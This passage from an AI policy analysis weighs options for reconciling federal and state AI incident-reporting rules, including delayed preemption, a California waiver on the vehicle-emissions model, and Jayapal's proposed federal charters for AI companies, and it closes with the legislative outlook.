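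The obvious fix is to delay preemption until the federal office works. State duties would end only after the Under Secretary had opened the reporting channel, hired staff and certified that both were ready. Companies would worry that a slow or hostile official might never certify this, leaving them under both sets of rules. A court could enforce a deadline for the decision. An automatic end date would be worse, because state duties could end before the federal office was ready.

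Another compromise would follow the US approach to car emissions. In 1967 Congress overrode state limits on vehicle pollution but let California, which had acted first, apply for a waiver. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that carmakers came to tolerate two standards, but not more. A federal AI law could similarly set one reporting rule and let California apply to keep a stricter one, such as a 48-hour deadline, if the national authority received every report at the same time as the state.

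Other proposals give the federal government more power but keep a role for the states. Alan Butler's plan to match the strongest state protections would fit a treaty statute well. Lieu would accept federal rules that displace some state ones, but he opposes a federal limit on how strict state rules can be. He is drafting a bill that sets minimum standards for testing, auditing and disclosure. Matt Schruers, speaking for industry, told the December conference that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wanted a harmonised national approach. A single filing system with a common definition would provide much of that.

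Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan by Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, to license AI companies under a system modelled on the supervision of national banks. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more. A National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones, oversee compliance and run federal tests, with advice from a bipartisan council of state attorneys general. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. A charter could require companies to admit treaty inspectors as a condition of doing business, which would settle who must let them in. States would have a say through the council but would not answer to the inspectorate separately. The plan is a framework and not yet a bill, and requiring Congress to vote on each large company would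 invite favouritism and delay.

None of these plans looks close to becoming law. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said Congress could combine it with related bills for a floor vote in December (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for frontier safety laws in January but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, since Democrats have just taken full control of six more of them. If so, an American diplomat with a question about a training run in Texas will have to contact more state offices until a federal one exists.
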